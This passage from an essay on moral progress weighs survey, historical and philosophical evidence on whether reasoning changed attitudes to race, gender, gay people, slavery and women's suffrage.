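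expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

where α is a constant and β measures how predictable people are at all. The weighting parameter φ divides the predictive work between the two earlier answers. A φ of 0.5 means that they count equally, as the settled model implies. The closer φ comes to 1, the stronger the evidence that some people made lasting changes. It is not the share of people who did so, and a few large changes can raise it.

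One of the questions was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all slips or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people as the evidence of lasting change. This probably undercounts the change, because the total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed their minds for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their second answer by chance. By either estimate, fewer than 2% of the sample changed their minds for good. With a φ of 0.62, this question showed more updating than three quarters of the others.

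Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence that people updated their views on 75 of 183 survey items, and little evidence on most of the rest. Those 75 included more than half of the items on race and more than half of those on gender. But many answers about race were so erratic from one interview to the next that Kiley and Vaisey hesitate to call them settled.

In a second study, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted several versions of the settled-dispositions and active-updating models to all three answers, analysing each panel separately. Across 536 combinations of item and panel, settled dispositions fitted better in 71% and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. On gender, settled dispositions fitted better in 89%. Only three items favoured updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, going to a bar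 and having a gun at home. The result for guns is reassuring, because someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later, so a sound test ought to find lasting change there. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* (Kiley, 2021) examined 544 items from ten panels and also found that attitudes are on average stable over the long term, though often unstable in the short term.

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge most of the limits of these results. Careless answers look the same as temporary changes of mind, so measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5. If the whole population moved the same distance in the same direction, the constant α would absorb the movement and φ would not reflect it. This matters because the argument from past prejudices is about a general move towards equality. The second study partly addresses this problem, since a model with no lasting individual change and no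 change in the average fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably.

But over four years, a panel of this size could easily miss a lasting change by 1% of adults every two years. If those changes all went in the same direction, they would move the average 20 points in forty years. The panels also began in 2006, long after the steepest changes in stated views on segregation and on married women's work. They are good evidence that adults seldom revise such views in ordinary times, but weak evidence about whether white Southerners changed their minds in the 1960s.

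Studies over longer periods find more change. Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age* describes an analysis by Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler of 46,510 Americans whom the GSS interviewed between 1972 and 2004. Older people's opinions shifted more often in a liberal direction than in a conservative one. The GSS interviewed different people each year, so the finding concerns the averages of generations, but it suggests that people can still change their minds after 30.

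### Race and gender roles

*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) makes the most extensive comparison, covering 283 GSS variables from 1972 to 2018. For each variable, it calculates how much knowing the survey year improves a prediction of someone's answer when their birth year is already known, and vice versa. The figures below are the square roots of the extra share of variation explained, so 0 means no improvement.

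| Attitude | Survey year (within cohorts) | Birth year (between cohorts) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Objection to a close relative marrying a Black person | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| White people's right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhoods | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| A law against racial discrimination in selling homes | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The man as breadwinner | 0.09 | 0.29 |

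Differences between cohorts were larger for 69% of all the variables. Squaring the figures in the table shows that birth year explains about twice as much variation as survey year on the three racial questions, and about ten times as much on the male breadwinner question. The comparison somewhat favours birth year, because respondents' birth years span more than a century and the surveys span less than half a century, but the contrast between race and gender roles is too large for that to explain.

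On race, some adults did change their minds. Downey finds that support for segregation, opposition to interracial marriage and unwillingness to vote for a Black candidate all declined even after allowing for the changing mix of generations. But Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85% of the change on interracial marriage to younger generations replacing older ones. The model separates the effects of age, period and cohort using assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the data.

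The Gallup figures in the previous section suggest that changed minds played a larger role, at least since 1991. That year, 48% of all adults approved of marriage between Black and white people, but only 27% of those aged 50 and over did. If about a third of adults were in that age group, just under 60% of younger adults approved. By 2021 those younger adults made up most of the over-50s, 91% of whom approved. People who approved may have been more likely to survive, and people who disapproved may have become more reluctant to say so, but these effects are unlikely to explain the whole thirty-point difference.

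Attitudes to gender roles fit the replacement model much better. Hout found that each cohort born up to 1966 rejected the idea of a male breadwinner more firmly than the one before, and that people born later hold much the same views as one another. Replacement will therefore contribute less and less as the older cohorts die out. It also cannot fully explain why agreement that the man should be the achiever outside the home rose by six percentage points between 2022 and 2024. Only about 4% of adults are replaced in two years, so replacement could account for at most about four of those points, even if every new adult agreed and everyone who died had disagreed. If the rise is real, some adults have changed their minds in favor of the traditional view.

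### How adults changed their minds about gay people

The best case of adults revising a moral judgement in large numbers concerns same-sex relationships, rather than racism or sexism. Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures for the whole period obscure a sharp break. Between 1973 and 1991, generational replacement raised approval by 4.8 points, but within-cohort change lowered it by 4.6, so the overall figure barely moved. Davis, in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, had seen this kind of conflict in other GSS items and compared it to passing weather and a slowly changing climate. Between 2002 and 2018, however, within-cohort change raised approval by 21 points, 79% of the total change.

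*A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) collects polls on same-sex marriage that also suggest people changed their minds. Between 2001 and 2019, support rose from 32% to 51% among baby boomers, most of whom were alive throughout, and from 21% to 45% in the generation before them. It roughly doubled among Republicans and among white evangelical Protestants. Kiley and Vaisey found active updating on all six gay-rights items in their panels. Support for legal marijuana also rose fast in those years, but they found only weak updating on that item and attributed the change mainly to generational replacement, so a rapid change in average opinion does not automatically produce a high φ.

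Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage*, however, reports on a Rice University study of 1,294 Americans, surveyed in both 2006 and 2012, which suggested that individuals' views had changed less than the polls had. Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict. At the pace Kranjac and Wagmiller measured for 2002 to 2018, within-cohort approval would have risen by about eight points in six years, which a panel of that size should detect. The Rice question was about marriage and Kranjac and Wagmiller's was about sex, but the polls that Kumar and colleagues collect were also about marriage. The panel therefore makes it less certain how much of the change came from adults revising their views.

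Lee and Mutz (2018) observed that scholars knew a great deal about who supported same-sex marriage but very little about what had changed people's views. Kumar and colleagues propose that many people changed their minds after discovering that someone they already loved or admired was gay. A father who learns this about his daughter sees how the prejudice harms her, and he already believes that she is a good person, so his attitude to her changes. Kumar and colleagues use consistency reasoning to explain how he could extend this change to other gay people: if there is nothing wrong with his daughter's relationship, and no morally relevant difference between her and a stranger, there is nothing wrong with the stranger's either. But he could instead decide that his daughter is an exception, which psychologists call subtyping.

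This account explains why prejudice against gay people fell faster than racism or sexism. Gay children are born into every kind of family, and people can conceal their sexuality, so a prejudiced man may learn that someone is gay only after forming a close friendship that the knowledge would have prevented. He knows a stranger's race at once, and American neighbourhoods and schools remain so segregated that he may have no close Black friends at all. Sexist men have always had wives, mothers and daughters, but their sexism shaped how they saw these women from the start, so they made no later discovery that might have challenged it.

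The timing is also consistent with the idea that knowing gay people changed minds. The AIDS epidemic of the 1980s forced many gay men to come out to their families, and Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that anti-gay attitudes declined more in states with higher rates of AIDS. Rosenfeld found that the share of Americans who reported having a gay or lesbian friend rose sharply during the 1990s. But gay people are more likely to come out to friends they expect to be kind, so some of the link between knowing a gay person and approving of gay rights must arise because people who already approve are more likely to be told.

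In March 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage why they had done so. According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, about a third said that they knew someone gay, and a quarter said that they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. Fewer mentioned equal rights. As with Phelps-Roper, introspection cannot settle the cause, because people who cite knowing someone gay may have reasoned carefully about consistency or may simply have extended their affection for that person to other gay people. Kumar and colleagues offer a theory of how people changed their minds, but nobody seems to have directly observed the reasoning step in those who did.

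Their other explanation involves less moral reflection. More Americans came to believe that people are born gay, and it is hard to blame people for what they did not choose. This is a change in a factual belief, and it doesn't change any intuition that the conduct itself is wrong. But believing that racial and sex differences are inborn tends to strengthen prejudice, because it makes inequality look natural.

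Law and leadership probably mattered as well. Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia* reports that Eugene Ofosu and others found that anti-gay bias was already falling and fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage. Kranjac and Wagmiller note that the researchers also found a backlash in some states that had not legalised it themselves before the federal ruling. Kiley and Vaisey emphasise that Democratic leaders, including President Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage during the years their panels covered, and that some Republicans followed. Voters who changed their minds to follow their party may not have thought about the question.

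People can also change their minds back, as the rise in anti-gay bias after 2020 suggests. But part of the rise among people under 25 may come from replacement, because over four years a large share of them turn 25 and new teenagers join the group.

### Can replacement pass on the results of reflection?

Even if most adults never revise their moral intuitions, someone's reflection may still shape their children's. A mother may reject an aversion and be unable to get rid of it, like the woman on the Alabama bus, but still take care not to teach it. A teacher who has read the arguments against segregation may persuade pupils who have no old intuition to overcome. In these cases reasoning causes the change indirectly, and the change spreads through the population as generations replace one another.

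Upbringing alone cannot explain why generations differ. If children simply copied their parents, and families of every outlook had equally many children, each cohort would have the same views as the one before it. Younger cohorts must have got their views partly from somewhere else, or from parents who taught more tolerant views than they held themselves. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for changes in education, religious attendance, political views, family structure, region and ethnicity, the replacement effect for the whole period shrank by 46%, while the within-cohort effect hardly changed. Almost half of the replacement effect was therefore associated with measurable differences between the generations. The analysis does not show how much of that was due to schooling, and liberal politics may be as much a result of tolerance as a cause of it.

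Young people may also do some of the reflecting themselves. GSS respondents are at least 18, so a girl who forms her views on race at 15 while arguing with her father enters the survey with those views already settled. For this reason, Kiley and Vaisey call for more surveys of adolescents. They also found that only people under about 30 were still updating their views on a few questions, including whether companies should make special efforts to hire and promote women.

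Generational replacement is not in itself evidence of reflection. Schools and parents taught racial ranking for generations in the same way that they later taught equality, and a child who absorbs equality from her textbooks may have thought about it no more than her great-grandmother thought about racial ranking. To show that reflection played a part, one would have to trace the new teaching back to people who reached it by reasoning. Replacement is also slow. Vaisey and Kiley point out that it allows old norms to persist even when the information around people has changed, though Vaisey suggests that stubborn older generations may be useful because they keep a society from overreacting to new information.

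## Did moral argument end slavery and legal segregation?

The British campaign against slavery is a good place to start tracing a new moral teaching back to people who reasoned their way to it, because it left an unusually full record. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that for most of the eighteenth century, the few Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade regarded it as a permanent part of the world. Yet Parliament banned British slave trading in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an Act to end slavery in most of the empire. Campaigners had argued for both laws for years, but historians dispute how much their arguments contributed to the result.

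### From Quaker meetings to Acts of Parliament

The Society of Friends, or Quakers, a Protestant group, was the first community to challenge slaveholding consistently. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, author of *Moral Capital* (2006), a study of how the British antislavery movement began, described their history in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Many Quakers owned or traded slaves, but from the 1680s a minority objected that slavery depended on violence, brought riches and encouraged pride, while Quakers professed peace, simplicity and humility. Quakers had no priesthood with the authority to silence this minority. By the 1770s the objectors had won the argument in Pennsylvania and were pressing it on Quakers in other colonies, and Quaker meetings began to expel members who kept slaves.

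These Quakers reasoned from principles they already held to a conclusion that cost some of them money. But Quakers in Barbados held the same principles, and the few who opposed slavery there made no headway. The difference was probably economic. In most northern colonies enslaved people made up 5% to 10% of the population and did work that poor white people also did, whereas the whole society of Barbados depended on sugar grown by enslaved people.

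At first the Quakers wanted to purify their own community. The quarrel between Britain and its American colonies made slavery a public question, because each side blamed the other for it. In 1772, in Somerset's case, an English court ruled that a slaveholder could not ship a slave out of the country by force, and many people took this to mean that English law did not recognise slavery at all. In 1787 a small group in London, most of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade.

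Its chief organiser, Thomas Clarkson, came to the cause through an exercise in reasoning, a 1785 Cambridge essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He entered to win the prize, and he did, but his reading for the essay disturbed him so much that he worked for the next two decades to end the trade.

The campaign grew faster than anyone had predicted. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 signatures, and Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar. The House of Commons voted that year for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords stalled, and the French Revolution soon made any reform look dangerous. An opportunity came in 1806, when the prime minister, William Pitt, died and a coalition that included several old opponents of the trade took office. The coalition lasted about a year,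 and abolishing the trade was one of its few achievements.

Many campaigners expected slavery itself to die out once ships stopped bringing new captives. When it did not, they asked for a register of slaves, then for milder treatment, then for gradual and finally immediate emancipation. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise, and as a result slaveholders lost many of their allies in Parliament. By the 1830s about a fifth of Britons over the age of 15 had signed a petition against slavery.

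The Act of 1833 set aside £20 million for the slaveholders, about 40% of a year's government spending, and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) describes how the government also eased the change for slaveholders by letting a regulated kind of forced labour continue under the name "apprenticeship". This lasted until 1838. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the whole effort against the slave trade cost Britain an average of about 1.8% of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867.

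### Did slavery stop paying?

The historian Eric Williams thought that self-interest explained abolition. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery had helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, and that British industrialists then turned against a plantation system they no longer needed. On his account, the West Indian colonies were already in decline and free trade was becoming the orthodoxy.

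Economic historians have since undermined the claim that the slave economy was in decline. Wyman-McCarthy reports that research in the 1970s showed the Atlantic slave economy remained profitable well into the nineteenth century. Seymour Drescher called the Act of 1807 "econocide" because, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Britain acted against its own economic interest. Brown says he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

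This evidence is strong against the idea that Britain gave up slavery because it was failing as a business, but less so against another economic explanation, that slavery still enriched slave owners while a growing number of people with political influence had no financial interest in it. Brown grants that much of the support for abolition came from people who were wealthy enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented those who did. Trade and manufacturing enlarged that class. Economic change could therefore have determined who had the power to act on a moral view without determining the view itself. Brown thinks historians have not yet settled how the Industrial Revolution and abolition were connected.

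### Reputation and honour

Brown's own explanation starts with the question of why some Britons began to act against the slave trade. Long before 1787, Britons who learned about the trade were often horrified but did nothing. In a later interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown compares them to people today who believe that eating animals is cruel and eat them anyway.

Brown argues that the American Revolution made opposition to slavery useful. Losing the colonies led the British elite to ask what was wrong with the empire, and taking a stand against slavery became a sign of personal and national virtue. Evangelical Anglicans hoped it would make piety respectable, Quakers used it to strengthen their identity as a group, and Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself. Brown can think of only one abolitionist, the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet, who had no other purpose that mattered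 at least as much. He does not conclude that the others were insincere. Opposing slavery also required almost no sacrifice from most of the public. A Nottingham shopkeeper who signed a petition gave up nothing, since the plantations were across the ocean.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010), according to a review in The New York Review of Books, that a sudden shift from old to new forms of honour explains the fairly rapid end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China, and British slavery and slave trading. He points out that people already knew the arguments against these practices, so the arguments alone cannot explain when the practices ended. Agnes Tam reaches a similar view of the slave trade in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. She holds that Britons had long understood slavery to be wrong but supported the trade because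 their shared idea of British honour included commerce and national prosperity. In her account, abolitionists succeeded by giving them reasons, as Britons, to redefine that honour.

Reputation and honour cannot entirely replace moral judgement as explanations of abolition. A practice can cause national shame only if enough people in the nation think it shameful, and opposing slavery could earn Evangelicals respect only among people who already disapproved of it. These accounts therefore explain the timing of abolition better than they explain why people disapproved of slavery.

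They also raise a difficulty for the argument from past prejudices. If most Britons already felt that slavery was wrong, the campaign led them to act on that intuition without having to change it. The intuition that did need revising, the racial ranking that made African slavery seem tolerable, largely survived. Brown says that nearly everyone on the European side, including opponents of slavery, still believed in some form of racial inferiority. The Acton Institute notes that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom.

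### Reasoning in defence of slavery

Defenders of slavery also made arguments. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. Roman law treated slavery as a merciful substitute for death, since a victor could have killed his captive. Members of Parliament who disliked slavery worried that freeing slaves without paying their owners would threaten every other kind of property. In the American South, George Fitzhugh argued in the 1850s that slaves were better off than free workers in the North, whom employers dismissed as soon as business slowed.

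These proslavery writers had replies to consistency arguments like Lincoln's. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would wish to be treated. James Henley Thornwell, a Presbyterian theologian in South Carolina, answered that the rule required a master only to treat his slaves as he could reasonably expect to be treated if he were a slave. This assumes that slavery is a legitimate station in life, which was the point in dispute, but a reader who already believed in a ranked society would not have noticed the assumption.

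Reasoning also misled some opponents of slavery. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson discusses the French mathematician and abolitionist Nicolas de Condorcet in the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*. Condorcet argued that women should have equal rights at once, because denying them was unjust. He thought slavery was unjust too, but proposed to free slaves over several decades. He imagined that people freed at once would take revenge and ruin the colonies, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson suspects bias, and the comparison with women supports her, though Condorcet could have replied that he expected no violence from women who gained the vote.

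Some proslavery arguments did lose their force. Brown says that critics in the later eighteenth century fiercely attacked the idea that slavery was a substitute for death, until people regarded it as a convenient fiction. He now gives such intellectual changes more weight than he did in *Moral Capital*. The substitute-for-death argument was vulnerable because it relied on a claim about how the captives had been taken, which witnesses could contradict. Arguments that relied on racial ranking lasted much longer.

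### Wage labour, revolt and experiment

The philosopher Nigel Pleasants maintains that a moral argument can overturn an institution only in the right material conditions. For slavery, he thinks the crucial condition was a working alternative, wage labour. His view fits the contrast between the Quakers of Pennsylvania and those of Barbados. It explains the timing less well, because English employers had paid wages for centuries before 1787.

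People also disagreed about whether free labor would work. Abolitionists claimed that free workers would produce more than slaves, and planters replied that nobody would cut sugar cane for wages. Brown judges that the planters were largely right, and plantation output did fall in many places. Anderson describes the same facts differently. As Tam reports her account, freed people grew food for their own families, recovered from injuries and refused to live under white bosses. White observers, who praised independence in themselves, called this laziness. Falling sugar exports showed that the plantations had depended on coercion, not that freed people were unfit for freedom.

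Anderson counts such episodes as part of moral inquiry. She argues that powerful people easily confuse what is right with what suits them, and that more discussion among themselves will not correct this. In her view, they listen when the people they dominate make it impossible to carry on as before. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while no free workers went south asking to be enslaved, and this refuted Fitzhugh more effectively than another pamphlet could have. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and concludes that freed people's demands produced freer systems of labour than the principles of many white abolitionists would have.

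Tam objects that Anderson's theory fits the British campaign badly because it requires the oppressed to take part directly and on equal terms. Most of those who petitioned and boycotted were white Britons speaking on behalf of enslaved people across the Atlantic. Tam is right about most of the movement, though there were exceptions such as Olaudah Equiano, a former slave who published his autobiography in 1789 and toured the country to promote it. Anderson's account works better for the colonies, where enslaved people themselves revolted. Even there, it is hard to separate a revolt's effect on people's moral views from the fear it caused. The Jamaican rising of 1831 showed that enslaved people did not accept their condition. It also gave Parliament reason to fear that keeping slavery might mean more burnt plantations and more troops, and a minister who voted for emancipation out of that fear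 was not responding to a moral reason.

### Could slavery have survived?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery could quite easily not have happened. He relies heavily on Brown. Wyman-McCarthy finds that almost all current scholars at least deny that abolition was inevitable, but notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American war, while MacAskill stresses what activists chose to do with it.

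In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours gives one argument that abolition was contingent: a lasting campaign to ban slavery began only once in history, whereas several societies should have started one independently if abolition had been bound to happen. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a campaign that spreads across the world leaves later societies no chance to start their own. Thousands of years without such a campaign show that moral disapproval alone was not enough, but they are also what one would expect if abolition became likely only under conditions that first arose in the eighteenth century.

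Brown thinks the improbable step was the appearance of a movement against slavery. Once each new generation took up the cause, some law against slavery became far more likely, whatever happened in any one election. He believes slavery could otherwise have lasted well into the twentieth century, though he accepts that nobody can prove it. Owners have used slaves as servants, soldiers, officials and sexual victims as well as field hands, and machines would not have replaced all of these.

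Logos' *What We Owe the Past* objects that MacAskill dismisses Williams with little discussion and cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against him, although Blackburn describes his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. The objection is fair as a point of scholarship, but it may do less to weaken MacAskill's conclusion. Williams had more than one thesis, and someone can accept that slavery helped to finance British industry while denying that economic decline ended slavery. A defence of Williams on Bunk, a history website, argues instead that historians credit the American Revolution with what the Haitian Revolution achieved. Enslaved people began the Haitian Revolution in 1791 and destroyed slavery in the richest colony in the Americas.

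British diplomacy and warships pushed Portugal, France, the Netherlands and others to give up the slave trade. Whatever part moral argument played in Britain's own decision, much of the world gave up the trade under pressure from a stronger country. Brown goes further and says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Vermont outlawed slavery in 1777 and Haiti abolished it without British persuasion.

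### Protest and segregation in the United States

In the United States, slavery ended in a civil war, and by the early twentieth century the Southern states had passed laws that separated Black and white people in schools, buses, restaurants and much else. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned segregation in most public places. In the years between, protesters organized boycotts, sit-ins and marches.

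Anderson uses this period as her second main example. White Southern leaders, she says, were willing to talk indefinitely. Protesters got results by disrupting business and by exposing the violence of the system on television. Northern companies, embarrassed by the pictures, pressed the Southern branches of their department stores to desegregate. This explains how practices changed, but not whether beliefs did, since a manager who opened his lunch counter to protect his company's sales may not have changed his mind about race.

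Two studies have tried to measure how the protests affected opinion. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares how counties voted with and without Black-led protests nearby between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow used a stronger design based on rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise affect how they vote in November, so differences in rainfall act somewhat like a random experiment. Violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by an estimated 1.5 to 7.9 points.

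In *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (2018), Soumyajit Mazumder used surveys of more than 150,000 people and found that, decades later, white residents of counties where civil rights protests had taken place were more likely to support affirmative action and less likely to express racial resentment. However, activists did not choose their locations at random. They may have preferred places where white residents were already more sympathetic, and tolerant people may have moved there since. Statistical controls reduce these problems but do not remove them.

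Both studies suggest that protest had effects large enough that they could decide a close election, but small compared with the changes in racial attitudes over the century. They also measure votes and survey answers, which can shift without any moral reasoning. A white voter in Ohio who saw police dogs attack teenagers on television might have inferred that segregation was unjust, or simply felt sick. The protesters' popularity does not explain their influence either. Gallup asked in 1961 about the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation, and 61% of those who had heard of them disapproved, while 22% approved.

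White opinion had also begun to change before most of the protests. According to the National Opinion Research Center, about 30% of white Americans thought in 1942 that Black and white children should attend the same schools. About half thought so by 1956, and more than 60% by 1963. In the South, the figure rose from 2% in 1942 to about 31% in 1963. The protests of the 1960s cannot have caused the early part of this change, but older arguments, including Myrdal's, might have contributed to it.

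### What historical cases can prove

Rehren and Blunden conclude that attempts to prove from history that moral reasoning directly caused moral progress have, for now, failed. They find the laboratory evidence no more convincing. Under their three conditions for inferring a cause, the record of abolition or desegregation can establish little.

To show that moral argument changed minds, we need evidence that the people who met the arguments were the ones who changed their views. Nobody can check this for eighteenth-century Britain, because there were no opinion surveys. Petitions show who signed them, but not what the signers had believed a year earlier or had read since. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace", had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it. He came to look back on it in horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge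 it seriously, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. His case is consistent with argument having changed his mind directly, but one famous convert is not a representative sample of the British public. Surveys do exist for segregation, but neither Wasow nor Mazumder followed the same people from before a protest to after it.

To have caused the change, the argument must also have come before it. Abolition clearly meets this condition in one respect, since Quakers were making the case a century before Parliament acted. But Rehren and Blunden point out that public moral speech often comes from people joining a cause that is already winning. Many of the sermons and poems of 1792 may have been effects of the change in opinion as much as causes of it. The same doubt applies to civil rights speeches, given the school figures.

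Finally, the argument can't be credited with the change if something else produced both. There are many candidates. A growing middle class could have supplied both readers for abolitionist pamphlets and voters hostile to the planters. Evangelical religion could have made people more willing to listen and to sympathise. In the United States, the war against Nazi Germany and increased schooling could have led some people to criticise segregation and made others more tolerant, even if they never heard the criticism.

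Even a case that met all three conditions would leave open whether reasoning caused the change. Clarkson and his colleagues circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and he recalled that it seemed to fill everyone who saw it with instant horror. Some viewers might have reasoned from the facts it conveyed, while others might only have felt pity. Rehren and Blunden cite research finding that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge of the other group.

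Kumar and May defend moral reasoning against Appiah and Pleasants. They answer Appiah that an argument can be familiar for a long time before it changes a belief, because people absorb it slowly, partly unconsciously, and in conversation with people they trust. They reply to Pleasants that a workable alternative is often part of the reasoning. Someone who accepts that factory farming is cruel may still think she cannot eat well without meat, and a good vegetarian restaurant removes that objection. Similarly, seeing free labour at work could have removed an objection to emancipation.

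The reply rebuts the inference that an old argument cannot have caused a recent change, but it also makes Kumar and May's position hard to test. If an argument can take a century to change people's views, and can do so without anyone being aware of it, then neither a quick change nor a slow one would be evidence against their position. Rehren and Blunden ask for positive evidence that many people reasoned their way to a new view, and a plausible story about how they could have done so is not such evidence.

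The evidence that moral argument played an indirect role is stronger. Quaker dissenters argued from their own principles for decades before their meetings agreed with them, and writing an essay on slavery led Clarkson to campaign against it. Without people like these, it is hard to see why a public eager to display its virtue, or a coalition looking for common ground, would have chosen the slave trade as its cause. Economic interest and fear of revolt could have led Parliament to reform slavery in many ways, most of which owners would have preferred to abolition. Moral argument gave rise to the demand that slavery end and discredited some of the excuses for keeping it. That demand then spread through religious networks, national pride, party politics and naval power, none of which required most people to reason about whether slavery was wrong.

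## What changed attitudes to women?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that an opinion rooted in feeling can grow firmer when argument goes against it. Someone who was persuaded by an argument may give up the opinion when the argument fails, but someone who holds it because of a feeling takes each lost debate as a sign that the feeling has some deeper ground, and soon thinks of new arguments for it. Mill thought feelings about the sexes were the most deeply rooted of all those protecting old customs.

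Mill's view implies that reflection can entrench an intuition as well as weaken it. Although he did not expect people to give up the principles they had grown up with at the first argument they could not answer, he thought they trusted custom and common feeling too much. Much of the first chapter of *The Subjection of Women* is therefore a debunking argument, which tries to show that the feeling in favour of male rule was not evidence for it.

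According to Mill, men ruled women before anyone had considered whether they should. Men were physically stronger, so in the earliest societies every woman was in bondage to some man, and the law later turned men's power into a right. Mill granted that a universal custom can be evidence that it is useful if people adopted it after trying the alternatives. But no society had tried equality, so people could not know from experience whether male rule was better.

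The custom's long survival does not show that it was harmless. Mill pointed out that Englishmen could legally own slaves less than forty years before he wrote, although few people profited from slavery and most others abhorred it. Power over women would outlast such systems even if it were unjust, because every male head of a household held it, from labourer to nobleman, and each woman lived under the eye of the man she would have to resist.

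Mill also distrusted the sense that male rule was natural. Aristotle had thought it natural for Greeks to rule barbarians, and American slaveholders had said the same of white rule over Black people. Foreigners from distant countries could hardly believe that England had a queen. The English were used to her, but they found it unnatural for women to be soldiers or members of Parliament. Mill concluded that "unnatural generally means only uncustomary". He thought women's apparent character was no better guide to their nature, because upbringing had shaped it. He compared men to people who keep half of a tree in a vapour bath and the other half in snow, then believe it grew that way by itself.

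These arguments remove a reason for male rule but do not show that equality is better. To show that, Mill relied partly on consistency reasoning. His contemporaries no longer let birth decide which careers a man could enter, and apart from the rules about royalty, the restrictions on women were the only ones still based on birth. He also saw no need for laws to keep unfit women out of a profession. No law requires blacksmiths to be strong, because weaker men can earn more at other work.

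Mill's theory of feeling also applies to his own readers. A man who was certain that women should obey could treat *The Subjection of Women* as another clever argument that missed the real reason they should. Mill expected male rule to be the last kind of rule by force to disappear.

### From published argument to the vote

Others had made this case before Mill. Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, and in an 1851 essay Harriet Taylor Mill, Mill's wife, argued that women should have the right to vote. *Gender and Sexualities* notes that Mill credited her with a major role in developing his own book.

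The Isle of Man let some women vote for its parliament in 1881, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. The table shows how many years passed between each published argument and some of the later laws.

| Law | Since Wollstonecraft (1792) | Since Taylor Mill (1851) | Since Mill (1869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1893 | 101 | 42 | 24 |
| Norway, propertied women only, 1907 | 115 | 56 | 38 |
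| United Kingdom, older and wealthier women only, 1918 | 126 | 67 | 49 |
| Switzerland, 1971 | 179 | 120 | 102 |

Wollstonecraft wrote mainly about education and only hinted that women should have political representatives, so 1851 is the fairer starting point. Measured from then, the delay still ranged from 42 to 120 years.

The dates show when the law changed, which may be long before or after most people changed their minds. Switzerland provides better evidence of opinion because its male voters decided the matter by referendum. About two thirds of voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959, and about two thirds accepted it in 1971. If 2% of voters were replaced each year, generational replacement could have raised support by at most about 24 points over those twelve years, but support rose by about 33. So either some men changed their minds or a different set of men turned out to vote.

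### Votes for parties

In most countries, politicians decided whether women could vote, and justice was not their only consideration. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) finds that a colonial or occupying power imposed the change in 28% of the countries that enfranchised women. Another 15% gave men and women the vote together, and 14% followed a mixed path, often after a dictatorship. The largest group, about 44%, let some men vote first and added women later.

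Teele uses party competition to explain the last group. A party that fears losing the next election has a reason to enfranchise women if it expects their support. Suffrage campaigners could tell politicians how women were likely to vote, and had an organisation that could bring women to the polls. On this account, a party can change sides without changing its view of women, which helps to explain some quick reversals. For example, the Liberals in Québec took up women's suffrage in 1939, when they hoped to win an election with women's votes.

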